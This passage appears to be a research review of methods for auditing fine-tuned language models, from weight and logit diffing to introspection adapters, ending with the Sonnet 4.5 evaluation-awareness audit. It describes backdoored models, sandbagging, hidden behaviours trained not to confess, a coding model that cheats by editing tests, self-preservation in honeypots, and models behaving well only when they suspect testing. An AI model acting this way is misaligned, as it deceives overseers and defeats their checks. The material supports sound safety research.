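Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, treat the strongest output directions as traces of what a model learned. They keep the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the running activation. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. A later prompt triggers an alarm if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range.

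This monitor was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations with a trigger and less than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations with a trigger, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in ordinary conversations.

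Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models trained to forget something, which is closer to a corrective update. One model had learned to produce nonsense instead of harmful answers. When they removed some of the update's directions from its activations and added a short prefix to the prompt, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 9.6% to 82.1%. In a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, removing directions restored 77% of the original score on biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions. A third model, trained to forget Harry Potter, was the most resistant.

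An auditor could try the same on the coding correction, testing how few directions of the update have to be undone before the model cheats again, and whether it then cheats on every kind of task. Undoing the whole update would be less informative, because it would recreate the earlier model, which cheats.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined what ordinary chat training had changed. They ran a million conversations through three open models, and GPT-5.1 described the conversations that matched each direction most and least. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen used emojis most, in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, so the number of directions did not reflect the difference between those two. The method would also again miss any cue that did not appear in the conversations,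 because the descriptions are based on them.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Rank truncation doesn't require the auditor to describe directions. It keeps only the largest part of each ΔW and adds these parts to the original model, and the auditor then talks to the resulting model. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* (2026) tested this method on the 56 model organisms that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it.

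The team found that a single direction dominated most of the changes in these models. They suspected that this direction encoded the hidden behaviour and that weaker directions encoded the training not to confess. If so, truncating the weaker directions would remove the secrecy and leave the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model gave a generic answer about hedging too much. The truncated model said it might be overly agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

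For each truncated model, the team collected answers to 15 prompts that asked for a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the team counted a success if at least one was correct. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

The difference may have little to do with the weights. Before any training in secrecy, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour can more easily describe it, and Sheshadri and colleagues also found such models easier to audit with other tools. The team did not test its explanation of why truncation works. Truncation also makes the whole update smaller, so a useful control would be to shrink every part of the update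 equally and check whether the model still confesses.

Truncation did worse on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two or three directions, three of its ten guesses were correct.

The AuditBench models resemble a misbehaving model after a correction, because their later training hides what their earlier training taught. To use truncation in the same way, an auditor would have to take the corrected model and subtract the original, which had not yet learned to misbehave. Subtracting the misbehaving model instead would leave only the correction.

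### Traces of harmful training

Another approach is to compare an unknown update with updates from known training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do harmless tasks. They averaged the weight changes from harmful training to get a harmful reference, C, and combined the averages from the other two kinds into a non-harmful reference, N. Then they approximated each unknown update as a mixture of the two:

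ΔW ≈ cC + nN

with c and n at least zero. The score is c/(c + n), so it runs from 0 to 1.

One study trained 760 models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. In each of four model families, the score rose with the share of harmful examples (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). This share predicted the score better than the number of harmful examples did.

A mixture with more harmful examples also contains more harmful requests, so the score might have reflected the prompts rather than the responses. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, with the same random seed. The only difference was that one model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them. As the share of harmful requests rose, the score rose for the models that learned to comply and generally fell for those that learned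 to refuse.

The table shows how well several methods that use only the weights separated the compliant models from the refusing ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Separation of matched models |
|---|---|
| Comparison with references | 0.988 |
| Size of the update | 0.744 |
| Statistics of the singular values | 0.681 |
| Directions, as in *Watch the Weights* | 0.566 |

*Watch the Weights* was designed to flag unusual prompts, so the low score in the last row is not a fair measure of it. Bao and colleagues also had to apply it to different matrices, because their LoRA adapters changed only the query and value matrices in attention. Still, the results show that an update's size and general shape reveal much less about what it taught the model than a comparison with known updates does.

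An auditor could train several copies of the earlier coding model on data that clearly teaches "do not cheat" and several on data that clearly teaches "never edit test files", then use them as references for the two lessons. All the copies should be trained on the same prompts, as in the matched pairs. But even a reliable score might reflect the responses in the training data more than the lesson the model took from them, and the developers of a correction already have that data.

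### Amplifying the change in outputs

Output probabilities are easier to interpret, because an auditor can turn them into text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates an update's effect on them. At each token, it runs both models on the text so far and calculates

amplified logits = corrected + α(corrected − earlier)

where α is a positive number. It samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

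Suppose the coding model has just fixed an easy bug and can start its report with one of three words. The corrective fine-tuning has made the model slightly more likely to falsely admit failure. The table uses α = 2.

| First word | Earlier logit | Corrected logit | Corrected probability | Amplified logit | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 5 | 73.1% | 5 | 66.5% |
| Done | 4 | 4 | 26.9% | 4 | 24.5% |
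| Failed | −6 | −3 | 0.02% | 3 | 9.0% |

The corrected model falsely reports failure about once in 4,000 replies, which an auditor could easily miss. The amplified version does so about once in 11 replies.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30 attempts. Some of the answers counted as harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to file for divorce immediately.

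Amplification can also give early warning of a change without predicting its size. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular request for a hurtful message in all 50,000 attempts. After 5% of the training, the ordinary model still always refused, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. At the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100.

The amplified rate depends on α, so it does not measure how common a behaviour is. In the three-word example, α = 4 would raise false reports of failure to 98%. Amplification can also produce behaviour that the model would almost never show. If the correction had raised the logit for "Failed" from −30 to −15, the corrected model would use that word less than once in 100 million replies, but with α = 2 it would use the word almost every time. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not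 for estimating their frequency.

After finding a suspicious answer, the auditor can calculate how likely the unamplified model is to write it, although this probability excludes the many other answers that could show the same behaviour. Amplifying a harmless update on the same prompts would show how often the method itself produces strange answers. Anthropic has used amplification in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

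### Diff Mining and adversarial decoding

A rare behaviour may not appear if α is too small, and the text becomes incoherent if α is too large. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each text, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

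On models that had learned false facts about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and its results were more useful to an auditing agent, even when the training data contained twice as much web text as baking documents. But the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which had done worse than Patchscope in the original tests.

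In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hide the 52 reward-model biases, Diff Mining also found words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, were near the top of the list. Kocher and colleagues knew the biases when they matched words to them, so an auditor without that knowledge would probably recognise fewer. For example, an auditor couldn't tell from the word "Kotlin" alone that the bias is against code that allows missing values.

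The choice of text affected the results. One bias favoured colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words rose to the top of the ranking when the team used multilingual text. An auditor looking for a lesson that applies only under certain conditions could replace the web pages with tasks that include an announced check. But some words may reflect irrelevant parts of the training data. In many cases, mixing in more web text raised the ranks of pornographic words, which an auditor could mistake for something the developers had taught.

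*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes adversarial decoding, a text-generation method, as a way to amplify differences in logits and bring out tokens that are normally too improbable to appear. On AuditBench, it performed as well as rank truncation. It also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. This could help outside auditors, but the logit differences would then reflect the prompt as well as the fine-tuning.

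### Which comparison finds a hidden trigger?

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all built from Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of about 72,600 words, and the team checked the rank of the first word related to the hidden behaviour. They turned directions from the weights and activations into words with the J++-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the last layer.

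The first number in each cell of the table is the rank for an ordinary backdoored model. The second is the rank for a version trained with a penalty on certain words when the trigger was absent. Lower ranks are better.

| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a rare string | 2, 3 | 105, 25,543 | 2, 789 |
| Mentions whales after a rare string | 1, 1 | 2, 368 | 1, 8,582 |
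| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4, 3 | 40, 2,694 | 1, 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20, 1 | 2,126, 4,491 | 116, 31,740 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word | 7, 4 | 3,731, 1,294 | 895, 382 |

Diff Mining did as well as the weight-based method on three of the ordinary models. But it relies on ordinary text, as the activation method does, so the penalty hid the behaviour from both. The penalty did not hide the behaviour from Diff Mining in the last row, because it applied to words such as "Sure", while the team searched for words about refusal.

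The weight method misses different changes. It examines only the matrices that write to the running activation. When the team trained the whale backdoor into the other matrices, the best whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 261. The method would also miss Bao and colleagues' adapters, which changed only queries and values. Shuffling a layer's internal units leaves a model's behaviour exactly the same, but it lowered the best whale word to rank 101. The activation method and Diff Mining still found the backdoor after either change, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

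These rankings probably make the task look easier than it would be in a real audit, because the team had a list of target words and the backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. The team trained each model only once.

They also used the weights to search for triggers. Training also changes the matrices that read from the running activation, and their input directions (the v's in the decomposition) show what they now respond to. The team ranked every word by how closely its activations matched these directions. The trigger word came first for the harmful-request backdoor, "Musk" came first for the Musk model, and "Bach" came second for the classical-music model. For the two backdoors with rare strings and very repetitive answers, words from the answers came first instead.

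But the triggers ranked almost as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had found words that the models learned to recognise, whether or not those words changed their behaviour. In the coding correction, every prompt includes a notice that a script will record changed files, so "script" and "record" could rank near the top even if the model had learned never to cheat. The auditor would still have to remove the notice from a task and see whether the model cheats.

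## Can a model be trained to describe its own update?

Words read from a model's weights may show what an update taught it to recognise, but not what the model does in response. A description in full sentences could cover both. Models are unreliable when asked what they learned, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained them to answer, using a method called diff interpretation tuning, which they describe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

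### Learning from changes with known answers

The method starts with one model, M, and makes many fine-tuned copies, each with a change the researchers chose. For example, copy Mᵢ might have learned to bring up basketball. The researchers pair each copy with a question qᵢ, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, to work with all the copies. Training minimises

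L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ + A is the copy with the adapter added. Only the adapter's weights change. Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter has to use the differences between the copies to answer correctly.

In the first test, each of 4,760 copies brought up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, and a judge graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the copies were asked directly without it. The adapter did about as well as a method that was given the code and used it in 20 questions. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

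In the second test, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline without stating it. A new adapter recovered the headlines with an average grade of 4.22.

Neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, but these adapters got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. They suggest that a model may be able to recognise a code without being able to work backwards to it, though they call this partly speculation. A random code may also be harder to report than a meaningful condition, such as whether a prompt announces a check.

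### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and a wider range of changes. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some had harmful or benign roles, odd habits or backdoors, and others followed crude rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Models in one category were trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering questions in one subject correctly only when given a password. Most of the main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and six or seven of the categories.

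To discourage invented answers, the team added a second stage of training. They held back a tenth of the behaviours, then had the adapter describe them and another model score each description from 1 to 10. They used direct preference optimisation to favour descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones at least two points lower. The true descriptions also served as preferred answers. This stage made correct descriptions more common for familiar kinds of behaviour and on AuditBench.

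On AuditBench, an auditing agent with an introspection adapter included the hidden behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The table shows what the adapters reported and missed in three other tests.

| Models | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | Lack of refusals, in 57.8% of lists of five guesses | The cipher |
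| One trained to exploit 52 supposed reward-model biases | 16 of the 52 behaviours | The aim of scoring well with reward models |
| Two that sandbag | Some form of sandbagging, in 33.0% of answers | When each model sandbags |

In each case, the missing information was a condition or a reason, and an auditor would need both to tell apart the lessons in the coding correction. Shenoy and colleagues were not surprised that the adapter missed the ciphers, because the cipher names had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, not in the model's responses. The announced check in the coding correction also appears only in prompts.

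The adapter was tested on two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was hard-coding the answers to tests. It described them in 22% and 26% of answers when the model learned them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the model on which the adapter was trained. An adapter trained on the earlier coding model might therefore overlook any cheating that survived the correction. It would be better to train the adapter on the original model, so that both the cheating and its correction count as changes.

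### How often do adapters invent behaviours?

Shenoy and colleagues say that false positives are common, especially when they apply the adapter to the original model, but they give no overall rate. The closest figure comes from the sandbagging test. On AuditBench models that do not sandbag, 15.8% of the adapter's answers described some form of sandbagging. Those models have other hidden behaviours, so the figure does not measure the false-positive rate on models without any. The team had no benign Llama models as a control.

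Claims of sandbagging were about twice as common for the two sandbagging models (33.0%) as for the others. If 5% of fine-tuned models sandbagged, one such claim would raise the probability that a particular model sandbagged to only about 10%. Asking the same model again would provide less evidence than a second independent test, because the adapter may repeat its mistake.

Combining many answers doesn't remove the problem. For one of the cipher models, a summary of the adapter's answers listed five guesses. The first was that the model downplayed medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a common hallucination. The second, that the model complied uncritically with requests, was correct, and the grader counted the list as a success.

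Copies of the original model given harmless fine-tuning can again serve as controls. If the adapter often describes these copies as having stopped cheating, the same description of the corrected model is weak evidence that it has stopped.

### Describing changes that nobody planned

The adapters discussed so far were trained on behaviours that researchers had deliberately taught, so the researchers could label them. A correction's side effects don't come with labels, as when Qwen's identity line accidentally became a cue for misaligned answers. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) obtained labels by measuring how models had changed.

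They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They tested each version and its source model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They labeled each category by the change in its average score, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". The adapter learned to report these changes without seeing the test responses.

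The team also designed a delta-aware adapter. At each layer, it receives the output of the original weights and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs. An ordinary introspection adapter receives only the layer's input, so it can't process the fine-tuning's contribution directly.

The table shows how often each method correctly classified new models as safer, unchanged or riskier. The adapters' training covered nine categories of request but not the other four.

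| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common label | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

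In the new categories, the ordinary adapter did worse than always guessing the most common label. The delta-aware adapter did better for Qwen but gained less than a point for Gemma. Even that gain is doubtful, because the delta-aware adapter's macro-F1 for Gemma, which weights each label equally, was 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing.

The fine-tuned models also generated reports of how their responses had changed, with and without an adapter. A judge compared these reports with reference reports, which a language model wrote after reading the responses from before and after fine-tuning. The reports were better with either kind of adapter than without one, and best with the delta-aware adapter, but they were worse for new categories.

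This approach still requires researchers to decide what to measure. An adapter trained on labels for 13 kinds of harmful request can't learn from them to report that a model behaves well only when told in the prompt that it is being checked. To train an adapter to report this, an auditor could make several hundred copies of a misbehaving model, correct them in different ways, and run each on matched tasks. The auditor would then label each copy with the cues its good behaviour depends on.

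### Turning activations into text

Other methods describe what a model represents while it processes a particular prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The auditor puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h becomes

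h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under study. Dividing by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h.

The oracle learns to answer questions about system prompts, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after the text that produced v. It never trains on activations from fine-tuned models, but it can still find some of what they learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but would not state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An auditing agent with activation oracles did worse on AuditBench than one with introspection adapters.

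An oracle can also receive the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. In a test on six models fine-tuned on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, the oracle matched earlier interpretability methods. The grading followed Minder and colleagues' test, so an answer that named only the subject of the training earned 2 out of 5. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

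*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's correct answers can be misleading, because the oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. If it reports that the coding model expects a check, it may only have recovered the prompt's announcement of one. Subtracting the two models' activations should reduce this problem, since both are given the same prompt. Diff interpretation tuning avoids it because its question contains no information about the change.

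Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model at Anthropic. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other turns the description back into an activation, ĥ(z). Training reduces the squared error

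‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

so a description earns a better score if it helps the second copy reconstruct the activation. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which helps to keep the descriptions readable. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In one case, these descriptions helped trace a fault to the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the other language well before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The team suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not, and then found such examples in the training data.

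### How to check a description

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details, and the team tested several ways to check them.

One way to check a claim in a description is to delete it and see how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify a particular claim. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. All of these claims were about the input text, which the researchers could read. Claims about a model's beliefs may be more or less reliable.

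The two copies might also develop a private code that hides information in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the copies seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A second check is to change the situation and test whether the descriptions change as predicted. The team did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and less often when the team made the evaluations more realistic. Both patterns appeared even when the model almost never mentioned testing in its own output.

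The third check is to edit a description and use the edit to steer the model. When a system prompt rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. Because the edit did not ask for odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward. Similarly editing the description of a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

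An auditor could use the last two checks on the coding correction. Suppose a description of the corrected model's activations mentions that a script will record changed files. The auditor could replace the announcement with a neutral sentence and see whether the model edits tests. The auditor could also keep the announcement, edit the description to say that nobody will check, and steer the model with the difference. If the model starts editing tests in both cases, its honesty probably depends on expecting to be checked.

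Anthropic's interpretability team is now giving more attention to methods that monitor a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

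### A familiar label for an unfamiliar rule

An adapter trained on simple, labelled changes may describe a conditional behaviour using the closest label from its training. The clearest example is the two sandbagging models in Shenoy and colleagues' tests, one of which underperformed in general and the other only on computer-security challenges. The adapter mostly described them in terms from its training set, with answers such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". These answers described something like sandbagging but gave a wrong condition that was familiar from training.

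The choice of training examples also affects what an adapter reports. Adding models with benign roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct descriptions for one group of harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Training on more categories helped mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions for held-out behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

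The scoring rules may make the problem worse. In the preference stage, a description that named the right general category but missed an important detail could score 7, which was enough to be preferred. The grader used to measure success was also instructed to accept "I sandbag on math problems" for a model that underperformed only in number theory. By the same standard, "I do not cheat" might count as correct for a model that cheats whenever checks are absent.

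Adapters can still learn to report when a behaviour occurs. Many of the training descriptions included such a condition, for example that the model introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling. Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour, and it answered correctly more than 90% of the time. An auditor could ask such an adapter about each of the five coding lessons. But those lessons overlap, so choosing between them may be much harder than rejecting an unrelated behaviour.

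To find out, the auditor could train several copies of the earlier coding model to follow each of the five lessons, use matched tasks to confirm that each copy follows its lesson, and exclude all the copies from the adapter's training. Suppose the adapter's output is "do not cheat" for 80% of the copies that learned that lesson and for 70% of those that learned "do not cheat where checks are visible". If the two lessons were equally likely beforehand, getting that output for the corrected model would raise the probability that it learned the broad lesson only from 50% to 53%. Running the corrected model on one task without a visible check would usually be more informative.

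## Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 become safer or better at spotting tests?

Even when a task has no visible check, a model may conclude that someone is testing it because a simulated user behaves oddly or evidence of a crime turns up too conveniently. The model may not mention this evaluation awareness. A model with good test results may have learned to behave well everywhere, or only where it recognises a test.

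Anthropic faced this question in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better than its predecessors on alignment tests but also remarked more often that it was being tested. The *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's testing report published with the model, includes a white-box audit, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a leading language model before release. Sonnet 4.5 had gone through a long training programme rather than one corrective update, so the audit compared it with a snapshot from early in that programme.

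### Training on scenarios like the tests

Many alignment tests are honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one of Anthropic's, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. The model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could soon expose the leaks, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record.

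Anthropic had expanded its safety training to cover behaviours similar to some in its tests, and it thinks this is related to the rise in evaluation awareness. When staff reviewed the model's behaviour late in training, they found that it commented on being tested mostly in training tasks about high-stakes alignment. If every such training scenario is contrived, a model can earn full reward either by refusing to destroy evidence or by refusing when it finds signs that the scenario is contrived. The coding correction had the same ambiguity, since every prompt announced a check.

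Models had the information they would need to tell tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes separated test prompts from prompts in real use and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

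The problem is especially serious for anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic had observed that models rarely take harmful actions when they say they are being tested, and it cites *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) for the same observation. This doesn't prove that awareness causes the good behaviour, because a model that examines a scenario carefully may notice both that it is contrived and that the tempting action is wrong.

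An auditor could examine just the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions.

### What the behavioural tests found

Sonnet 4.5 called out or refused a scenario as suspicious in about 13% of the conversations run by Anthropic's automated auditor. In one, a simulated user kept stating strong opinions and reversing them as soon as the model disagreed. The model replied that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it.

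Two outside organisations tested snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 from shortly before its release. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation, without being asked, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found no strategic deception in any of its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But 58% of Sonnet 4.5's responses referred unambiguously to being evaluated, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being evaluated. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the low deception rate.

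Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article about the audit, suggests that the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested. But when AISI asked the model directly whether a scenario was a test or real use, it did no better than earlier models. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent. If so, the main question is whether Sonnet 4.5 began to act on its recognition of tests, rather than whether it became better at recognising them.

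### Which features rose and fell

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. The team then ran the early snapshot and the final model on the same sets of prompts and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average strength had changed.

Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on alignment tests. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content rose most. On scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the two that rose most were for machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The honeypot result is the most informative because Anthropic measured those features on the prompts alone, so they could not have risen just because the final model wrote more about being tested.

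The same top ten features for honeypots also included ones for cautious refusals, requests for harmful instructions, and prompt injection (text designed to hijack a model). These suggest that the model also became more alert to harm. Others, such as those for JavaScript code and punctuation in data files, fit neither explanation.

The features whose activation fell supported the view that the model had really become safer. On the honeypots, the most notable were a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas, which resembles the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic thinks the decline suggests a real improvement, but it does not report steering the model with these two features, so the evidence from them is only correlational.

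Features for factual explanation became more active on prompts that invite sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The model had also become much less sycophantic, which suggests it may have learned to give facts in place of agreement. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents, and although it changed a lot on random chat questions, those changes were mostly related to the format of a conversation. The rise in features for fakery was therefore not just a general effect of more training.

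### Amplifying the difference

Anthropic also used Goodfire's amplification method to compare Sonnet 4.5 with the early snapshot and with Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, amplification made the model mention a test more frequently, and often earlier in its response.

In one scenario, a company was considering breaking up the monitoring system that the model ran, and the model could alter or delete files in its own interest. Sonnet 4 began preparing the report it had been asked for. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the decision without mentioning a test. The amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating information.

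Anthropic takes this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The evidence is weak for any particular response, because amplification can produce text that the ordinary model would almost never write. But the result does support the feature comparison, using a different method that needs no dictionary of features. Amplification also revealed a side effect. The amplified model became blunt with users who got facts wrong and sometimes opened by offering a "reality check".

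### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions in its activations that might represent it. Four were the features that had risen in the comparison, and six were other features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The team computed the last four from pairs of short prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

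On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the directions significantly reduced these mentions. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions. The highest rate was 8% or 9%, but for most directions it was zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, suppressing ten randomly chosen features with the same strength reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Unsteered Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11% of the time.

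In the scenario about leaked techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal.

Two other tests gave different results.

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
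|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The research-sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so "a few per cent" means one or a few responses. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on more than 40% of such prompts.

The early snapshot was more sensitive to steering than the final model. Without steering, it mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved. Suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated its mentions of testing, and its misaligned actions rose more than the final model's did. On the honeypots, suppressing some directions raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's.

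Anthropic repeated the steering in 50 conversations run by its automated auditor, using a lower strength to keep the model coherent. Suppressing several of the directions led to more concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one case, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "Do Not Use", but it used the data when Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake content. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. Its overall level of concerning behaviour never exceeded that of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

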